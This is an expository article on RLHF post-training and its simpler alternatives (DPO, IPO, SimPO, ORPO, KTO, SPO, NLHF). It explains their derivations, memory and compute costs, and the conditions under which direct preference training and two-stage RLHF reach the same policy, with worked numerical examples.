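# Simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback: what each part of the pipeline contributes

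## The standard pipeline and its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices moves the model toward the kind of answer people pick. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summarization, before it became famous with ChatGPT.

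RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model once it has learned to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into three kinds of training. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer in the right format. Preference fine-tuning, where RLHF dominates, shapes style and other qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on problems where a program can check the answer.

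Standard, two-stage RLHF fits a reward model, then optimizes the policy (the model in training) against it. It works, but it uses four large networks at once, and researchers have proposed ways to remove most of them. What is lost by removing a part depends on what that part did.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The best-known recipe comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning, is ordinary next-word prediction on better text. The resulting model is later used as the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy.

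Demonstrations are expensive, though, and there is no single correct answer for something like tone or tact. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the OpenAI contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs.

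These rankings are noisy. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so nobody can treat the pairs as a list of facts about which answer is better. Fitting anything to them requires some account of how quality turns into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

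$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response to the second, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the probability is σ(2 − 1), or about 0.73, so the higher-scoring answer should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero should be, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

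Nobody observes the scores, so a network has to estimate them. The reward model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the last layer, the one that outputs next-word probabilities. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimize the average of

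$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if the labeler picked the lower. The surprising choice also pushes on the scores about 2.7 times as hard as the expected one.

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, such models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. This is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, so it is about as good as one could expect. But the reward models still disagreed with a human on about three pairs in ten, and the next stage trains the policy intensively to raise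 the reward model's score.

### Raising the reward

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without people. InstructGPT's last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy π generates a response, the reward model scores it, and training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

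The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference policy, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In practice, each response's reward is reduced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. With β = 0.1, a response ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

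The penalty is there because the reward model learned mostly from responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, and nobody has checked its scores on very different responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the policy to responses the reward model can score accurately. It also preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise converge on a single high-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues add that an unconstrained policy may raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

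A response consists of discrete words, so gradients can't pass from the reward back through the sampled text to the policy's weights. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, most often an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A second trained network, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction and lowers the probability of those that score below it. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule removes any further gain from moving a probability in the favored direction once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. After a few passes over the batch, the old responses no longer represent what the updated policy would generate, so the next round starts with new ones.

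The recipe worked well enough to become the standard. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What each part costs

Five parts of this pipeline are candidates for removal: the reward model, the Bradley–Terry assumption, fresh sampling, the reference policy and the critic. They add very different amounts of overhead, and in different places.

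According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), a network in training needs about 18 bytes of memory per parameter, because the hardware has to hold gradients and optimizer state as well as the weights. A frozen network needs about 2 bytes per parameter. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 126 GB each, and the reward model and the reference policy take 14 GB each. The total is 280 GB, compared with 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning.

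Dropping the critic saves 45% of that memory, while dropping the reward model saves only 5%. A developer who drops the reward model also avoids training it separately, running it to score every response, and rescaling its outputs to keep PPO stable.

The 280 GB is a lower bound because it leaves out activations, the intermediate results that accumulate during a training step. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes activations and puts PPO at more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, compared with 2.2 times in Srivastava and Aggarwal's count. Memory is tight even on good hardware. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports moving the reference policy and the reward model out of GPU memory for a run with 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 processors each.

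The reference policy can take almost no extra memory. Santacroce and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights turns the policy back into its own reference, and the critic back into the reward model it started from. Sharing the networks this way reduced memory use by about 20% with no loss of performance. Using the reference policy still requires a forward pass over each response and a choice of β.

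Generating new responses during training is slow. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that it took more than 68.4% of the running time of RLHF. For reasoning models, which produce long outputs, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and in the usual synchronous setup the update waits for the slowest responses. In the million chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response was 378 tokens long and the 95th percentile was 1,373, so toward the end of a batch expensive hardware is working on only a few long responses. A method that learns from a fixed dataset avoids nearly all of this generation time.

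The Bradley–Terry assumption takes up no memory and saves computation. A reward model scores nine responses in nine passes, while a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates which one people would prefer, needs 36 passes to compare every pair. Dropping the assumption is therefore justified only if it improves accuracy. It might, because giving each response one score puts all the responses to a prompt in a single ranking, and the combined preferences of many people may not fit one.

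The effort of tuning is harder to quantify. Srivastava and Aggarwal count five to seven core settings for supervised fine-tuning, another two to four for direct preference optimization (DPO), and often twelve or more for PPO. The PPO settings also interact. Some belong to one part, like β for the reference policy or the weight of the critic's loss. Others, such as sampling temperature and response length, come with fresh sampling. Raising either can help the policy find better answers, but can also make the rewards noisier and leave less memory free.

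### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Writers who call a method "reward-free" may mean that it has no separate reward network, that it does not assume a reward function exists (that is, that one score per response can account for people's choices), or that it involves no reinforcement learning. A method can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For instance, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often has no reward network, because a unit test or proof checker marks the answer, but it still uses reinforcement learning and a reward.

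DPO fits the policy to preference pairs with a classification loss, so it needs no separate reward network, reinforcement learning, critic or fresh samples from the policy. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, from which Rafailov and colleagues derive it. That model assumes that each response has a score and that the difference between two scores determines how likely one response is to be preferred. In DPO the score is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, as the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", indicates.

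Liu and colleagues say DPO inherits the assumptions that a single hidden score explains preferences and that the sigmoid of the score difference gives the probability of a choice. The first can hold without the second, for example if labelers always pick the higher-scored answer, however small the gap. Liu and colleagues also describe a more general objective, due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which starts from the probability that the policy's response beats one from the reference policy and does not use a score. If one takes the log-odds of that probability, this objective has the same best policy as the PPO and DPO objectives when Bradley–Terry holds, but may not otherwise.

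Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept reinforcement learning but dropped the assumption that a reward function exists. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), aims at a minimax winner, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time. A judge compares each sample with other samples from the same policy, and PPO or a similar algorithm maximizes the share of comparisons the sample wins. This share is still called a reward, but it changes as the policy's outputs change. Swamy and colleagues list DPO among the "reward-based" methods, which makes sense if "reward-free" means that a method doesn't assume a reward function, rather than that it doesn't train a reward network.

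SPO needs a source of pairwise judgments throughout training. These can come from people, a suitably prompted language model, or a preference model that the developer has already fitted to a dataset. A fitted preference model takes the place of the reward model, so the pipeline has no fewer learned networks. SPO also needs at least two samples per prompt before it can score anything, whereas a reward model can score a single response.

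Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) likewise drops the reward network and the assumption but keeps reinforcement learning. It trains the policy toward the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. It replaces the reward model with a preference model and keeps the KL penalty, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The original paper, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), also allows training directly on human judgments, without a learned model, if people are available to compare any two responses immediately.

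The table compares these methods by which parts of the pipeline they keep. It includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward instead of the critic's prediction.

| Method | Separate reward model | Assumes a reward exists | Reinforcement learning | Fresh samples | Reference policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
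| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO | yes, or an automatic checker | yes | yes | yes, several per prompt | yes | no |
| DPO | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| NLHF | no, but needs a preference model or human judges | no | yes | yes | yes | not required |
| SPO | no, but needs a source of pairwise judgments | no | yes | yes, at least two per prompt | no | depends on the RL algorithm |

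## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

DPO removes the need for a separate reward model by writing the reward in terms of the policy. The method is a single loss function that takes a few lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues released it in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of the RLHF pipeline and most "aligned" models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

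### Four steps from the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective of standard RLHF: the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues solve this problem on paper instead of approaching the solution by reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, so for a single prompt the objective equals

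$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

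The objective is now −β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, plus β log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies a response's odds against another by e³, or about 20.

Researchers knew this formula well before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

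The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

An optimal policy therefore determines the reward for which it is optimal, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The part it determines, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward.

In the third step the unknown term disappears. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both scores and cancels. What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains two policies and no reward:

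$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is the same maximum-likelihood fit that produces a reward model, except that the score is now r̂, the implicit reward of the trainable policy π_θ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

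Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. The same approach works for longer rankings, such as those OpenAI's contractors produced, because Z(x) also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward written as β log(π/π_ref) can express everything that an ordinary reward model can, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each such family of reward functions has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). In DPO, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 sets the zero point of the reward, which InstructGPT's developers had to choose by hand.

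### One update in numbers

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios and the margin between the implicit rewards are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose an update raises the natural log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one has 37% of its old probability. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or 0.554.

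These big changes in probability for a modest drop in the loss require only small changes per token, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Getting the loss down to 0.1 takes a margin of about 2.25, which at β = 0.1 is a gap of 22.5 nats. If both responses have 200 tokens, a shift of about 0.06 nats per token in each, in opposite directions, is enough.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and scales both by

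$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

Leaving β aside, this weight is 0.5 before the update and 0.43 after it, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less effect on the update. A pair with a margin of −0.3 would have a weight of 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin, though. If the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected response by 4, the margin would also be 0.3, so the probability of chosen responses can fall during DPO training.

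For each pair of responses, an update needs two log-probabilities from the policy and two from the reference policy. The responses come from a fixed dataset and the reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities beforehand. The reference policy is normally the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

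### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, DPO still fits the closest Bradley–Terry scores and finds the best policy for those scores, which may not be the policy people would want. Two-stage RLHF with an ordinary reward model has the same problem because it fits the same scores. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods have the same optimum whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, if the best-fitting scores are finite.

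It also requires the policy class, meaning all the policies the network can represent, to contain π\*. π\* is optimal among all possible distributions, but a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of them. If π\* is not one of these, the policy class is misspecified.

The data must also cover the relevant responses, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a dataset that compares only A with B. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, say at 3 to 1, but doesn't constrain the probability of C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%. The example uses the loss of IPO, a variant of DPO, but DPO's loss also depends only on that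 ratio.

Finally, training must reach the minimum of the loss, but in practice developers run gradient descent for a limited number of passes over the data. Often the loss has no minimum. If each pair has a single label and the policy is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows, so the resulting policy depends on when the developer stops training.

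### IPO: a finite target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this last problem to the way Bradley–Terry treats near-certain preferences. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, a 99.9% chance to 6.9, and certainty to an infinite difference. But if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, even a policy that never produces one of them has a KL divergence of only log 2, so its penalty is 0.693β. For any β, a large enough reward difference outweighs that penalty, and an infinite difference makes β irrelevant.

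The labels for a pair of responses are often unanimous, even though people in general rarely are. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a single labeler always produces a 100% win rate for one side. DPO can therefore push the probability of the rejected response to zero based on one person's choice.

Two-stage RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward model fits the labels imperfectly, which keeps the score differences finite and the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. This is perhaps the clearest case of a component having a useful effect that it wasn't mainly designed for.

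Identity preference optimization (IPO) fixes the problem by changing what the policy maximizes. Their general objective applies an increasing function to q, the probability that a response beats another one, before subtracting the KL penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, DPO and standard RLHF correspond to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%. IPO uses q itself, which can't exceed 1, so no preference is strong enough to cancel the penalty. The loss is a squared error:

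$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target comes from counting each pair in both orders. The label is 1 in one order, which pulls the gap toward 1/β, and 0 in the other, which pulls it toward 0. The loss is lowest halfway between them, at 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β = 0.1. The update in the example above, with a gap of 3 nats, would cut the IPO loss from 25 to 4. Once the gap passes 5 nats, IPO training reduces it, while DPO training would keep widening it.

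When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one always wins, DPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 1 whatever β is. IPO's gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three possible actions on a dataset of three comparisons ranking them. DPO converged on the top action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when the penalty was strong. These experiments confirm the mathematics but involve no language models, and they do not show that this kind of overfitting is what limits DPO in ordinary use, where developers stop training early.

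*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* also describes IPO's squared loss as keeping the policy's log-ratios near those of the reference. But IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this doesn't keep the probability of either response near its reference value.

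*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the fixed target may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. If the reference gives the rejected response 8 nats more log-probability than the chosen one, an IPO policy with zero loss at β = 0.1 still gives the rejected response 3 nats more. Whether this is a defect depends on how the probabilities are used. A KL-regularized policy is supposed to keep some of the reference's behavior, and a long, good answer usually has a lower total probability than a short, bad one.

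### SimPO and ORPO: no reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, do treat such rankings as a defect. A model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference policy involved, so they argue that training should reward the same quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, they found, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) therefore uses this average as the implicit reward:

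$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's.

Longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, and SimPO corrects for this by dividing by length. A response of 100 tokens that averages −1 nat per token has a total log-probability of −100, and one of 200 tokens that averages −0.9 has a total of −180. If people prefer the longer one, training on totals would have to raise its log-probability by 80 nats relative to the other just to make them equal. DPO removes most of this gap by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability, which is also lower for long responses. When Meng and colleagues removed the length normalization from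 SimPO, the model drifted toward longer and worse text.

SimPO's β only sets the scale of the rewards, since there is no KL penalty for it to control. Values between 2 and 2.5 worked well, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the two responses above have rewards of −2 and −1.8, and the loss is 1.17 if people prefer the longer one. To reach the margin, the longer response's average log-probability would have to be half a nat per token higher than the other's. The margin resembles IPO's target, but SimPO's loss is still 0.693 when the difference in rewards equals γ, and it continues to fall beyond that point.

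SimPO gives up the derivation. Removing π_ref from the four steps above would amount to using a uniform reference, which assigns the same probability to every string of text, including gibberish. That version still has a closed-form optimum, but SimPO also divides by length, so the terms containing Z(x) would have different divisors for responses of different lengths and would not cancel. No theorem establishes which KL-regularized problem SimPO solves, so its justification has to be empirical.

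Removing the reference model saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, although computing DPO's reference log-probabilities beforehand saves the same amount during training. It also warns that a policy without a reference can more easily collapse or drift, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed low in their runs, and credit a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the tendency of large models not to forget what they know. These safeguards are part of the training setup rather than the loss.

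Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference policy and the separate fine-tuning stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from a preference dataset, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones. This makes sense, since both answer the same prompt in the same general style, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalize the rejected one.

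ORPO adds that penalty. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, which is a typical probability for one token, and let the odds be p/(1 − p). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The term before λ is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the rest compares the two responses. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the fine-tuning term is 0.693 and the comparison term is 0.511. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. At λ = 0.1, the comparison contributes 0.05 to a total of 0.74, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response, with a small correction from the comparison.

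ORPO's fine-tuning term partly replaces the reference policy. ORPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting point, but the fine-tuning term keeps pulling the policy toward the chosen responses, so training can't reduce the loss simply by making both responses unlikely. However, ORPO depends on how good the chosen responses are in absolute terms, because it trains the model to reproduce them. DPO only needs the chosen response to be better than the rejected one, even if both are poor.

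### KTO: no pairs

All of these loss functions need two responses to the same prompt, but much of the feedback that products collect is about one response at a time, like a thumbs-up or a complaint. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which is designed for such labels. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. The theory holds that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and become less sensitive as either grows.

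KTO keeps the reference policy and uses the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), without β, as the reward of a response. Its reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The value of a labeled response is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

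and the loss, in the form that *MR-Align* (2025) gives, is the average of λ_y − v(x, y), where λ_y is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the sigmoid because Kahneman and Tversky's original curve, a power function, is numerically unstable in training.

With β = 0.1, both weights equal to 1, and a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is 1 nat, the reference point is 1 nat. A good response whose log-ratio has risen to 2 nats is 1 nat above that point, and its loss has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.475. A bad response whose log-ratio has fallen to −1 nat is 2 nats below the reference point, and its loss is 0.45. A good response's loss doesn't improve if its log-ratio rises only as fast as the average.

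KTO's two weights let a developer compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues matched DPO's performance with KTO after discarding up to 90% of the good examples. The shape of the loss also affects how much each example influences training. DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy misranks it, up to a maximum. KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so a response has almost no effect if the policy's implied score for it strongly contradicts its label. This limits the damage from mislabeled examples, but it also keeps the policy from learning much from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

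KTO doesn't train on pairs, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that a good or bad label is meaningful without a comparison to another response. Two labelers who rank responses the same way may draw the line between good and bad in different places, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid.

### Why DPO and two-stage RLHF can return the same policy

DPO's derivation suggests that it reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF in fewer steps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods return the same policy under three conditions. First, the reward models and policies must form matching classes, meaning that each reward function the reward model can represent is the log-probability of some policy the policy network can represent, and the reverse. Second, both methods must optimize exactly. Third, the best policies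 must lie in the policy class. If there is no reference policy and a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty, only the first two conditions are needed.

This is because maximum likelihood gives the same answer regardless of how one labels the candidates. Someone who sees seven heads in ten tosses can estimate the probability of heads as 0.7 or the log-odds as 0.85, and both numbers describe the same coin. A reward function and its best policy are related in the same way, because the second step of the derivation translates one into the other.

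Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, seven choose A, the reference policy gives the two equal probability, and β is 1. The reward model that makes these choices most probable scores A higher than B by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those scores, which multiplies the reference odds by e^0.85. The odds become 7 to 3, giving A a probability of 70%. DPO directly finds the policy that makes the same ten choices most probable, without a separate reward model, and that policy also has odds of 7 to 3. At β = 0.1, both methods would still produce the same policy, but its odds would be about 4,800 to 1, favoring A far more strongly than the people did.

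The equivalence doesn't depend on two of the four premises, the Bradley–Terry model and good coverage, though they determine whether the shared answer is a good one. Swamy and colleagues' result holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses. If the data leave some responses undetermined, as with C in the example above, both methods have the same set of optimal solutions, and the details of training determine which one each method reaches.

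The equivalence depends on exact optimization and on the reward model and policy belonging to matching classes. Matching classes are a fair approximation of common practice, because developers often build both models from the same checkpoint. The match is imperfect because an ordinary reward model reads the whole response and outputs one number, while DPO's implicit reward has to be a sum of contributions from individual tokens, and those contributions also determine what the policy writes next.

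Swamy and colleagues describe both methods as projections, or searches for the nearest available point. DPO finds the policy nearest to the data. Two-stage RLHF finds the reward function nearest to the data, then the policy nearest to that function's optimum. The second step loses nothing if the policy class contains the optimum. If it doesn't, the two methods use different measures of nearness. DPO uses how well the policy's implicit rewards explain the recorded choices, while reinforcement learning uses the expected reward and KL penalty of the responses the policy generates.

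## When direct training and two-stage RLHF reach different policies

DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent only if the model classes match and the policy class contains the best policy. Real systems often break these conditions. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, and many developers save memory by training only a small fraction of the policy's weights. The two methods can then return different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

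### Four combinations of model classes

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows which method does better under those ideal conditions. The paper assumes that a true reward exists and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. A policy's value is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward. A reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains π\*, the policy with the highest value. The table includes online DPO, which applies DPO's loss to newly labeled pairs of responses from the current policy.

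| Reward class | Policy class | Result with unlimited data and exact optimization |
|---|---|---|
| adequate | adequate | Both methods find π\* |
| adequate | too weak | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| too weak | adequate | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| too weak | too weak | No fixed order; if the classes match, the methods tie and online DPO can beat both |

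Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the tie in the top row. They argue that the two methods have the same goal only if the reference policy is good enough for π\* to favor the responses people prefer. If the reference policy strongly favors the worse response, π\* may favor it too, as in the IPO example above. But given the true preference probabilities, DPO's loss is also lowest at this π\*, so the KL penalty limits both methods equally.

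To show what a weak policy class does, Shi and colleagues use a problem with three possible responses. Responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 12, response 3 has a reward of 0, β is 1, and the reference policy gives each response the same probability. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between −2 and 2, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$[\,e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\,]$$

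This policy can make response 3 less likely only by favoring response 1 over response 2, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning favors response 1 to make response 3 less likely. At θ = 2, response 1 has 87% of the probability, response 3 has fallen from 33% to 12%, and the policy's value has risen from 8 to 9.9.

DPO leaves θ at 0. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push θ up, comparisons of 2 and 3 push it down equally, and comparisons of 1 and 2, which each response wins half the time, keep it at 0. DPO has to fit all these comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning can ignore the tie between responses 1 and 2 because the average reward doesn't depend on it. Online DPO also leaves θ at 0, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that makes online DPO approximate the RLHF objective when the policy's implicit rewards are close to the true ones.

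With a weak reward class, the same example gives the opposite result. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give response 3 the average of the scores of responses 1 and 2. The best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning favors none of them and returns the reference policy, while DPO finds π\*.

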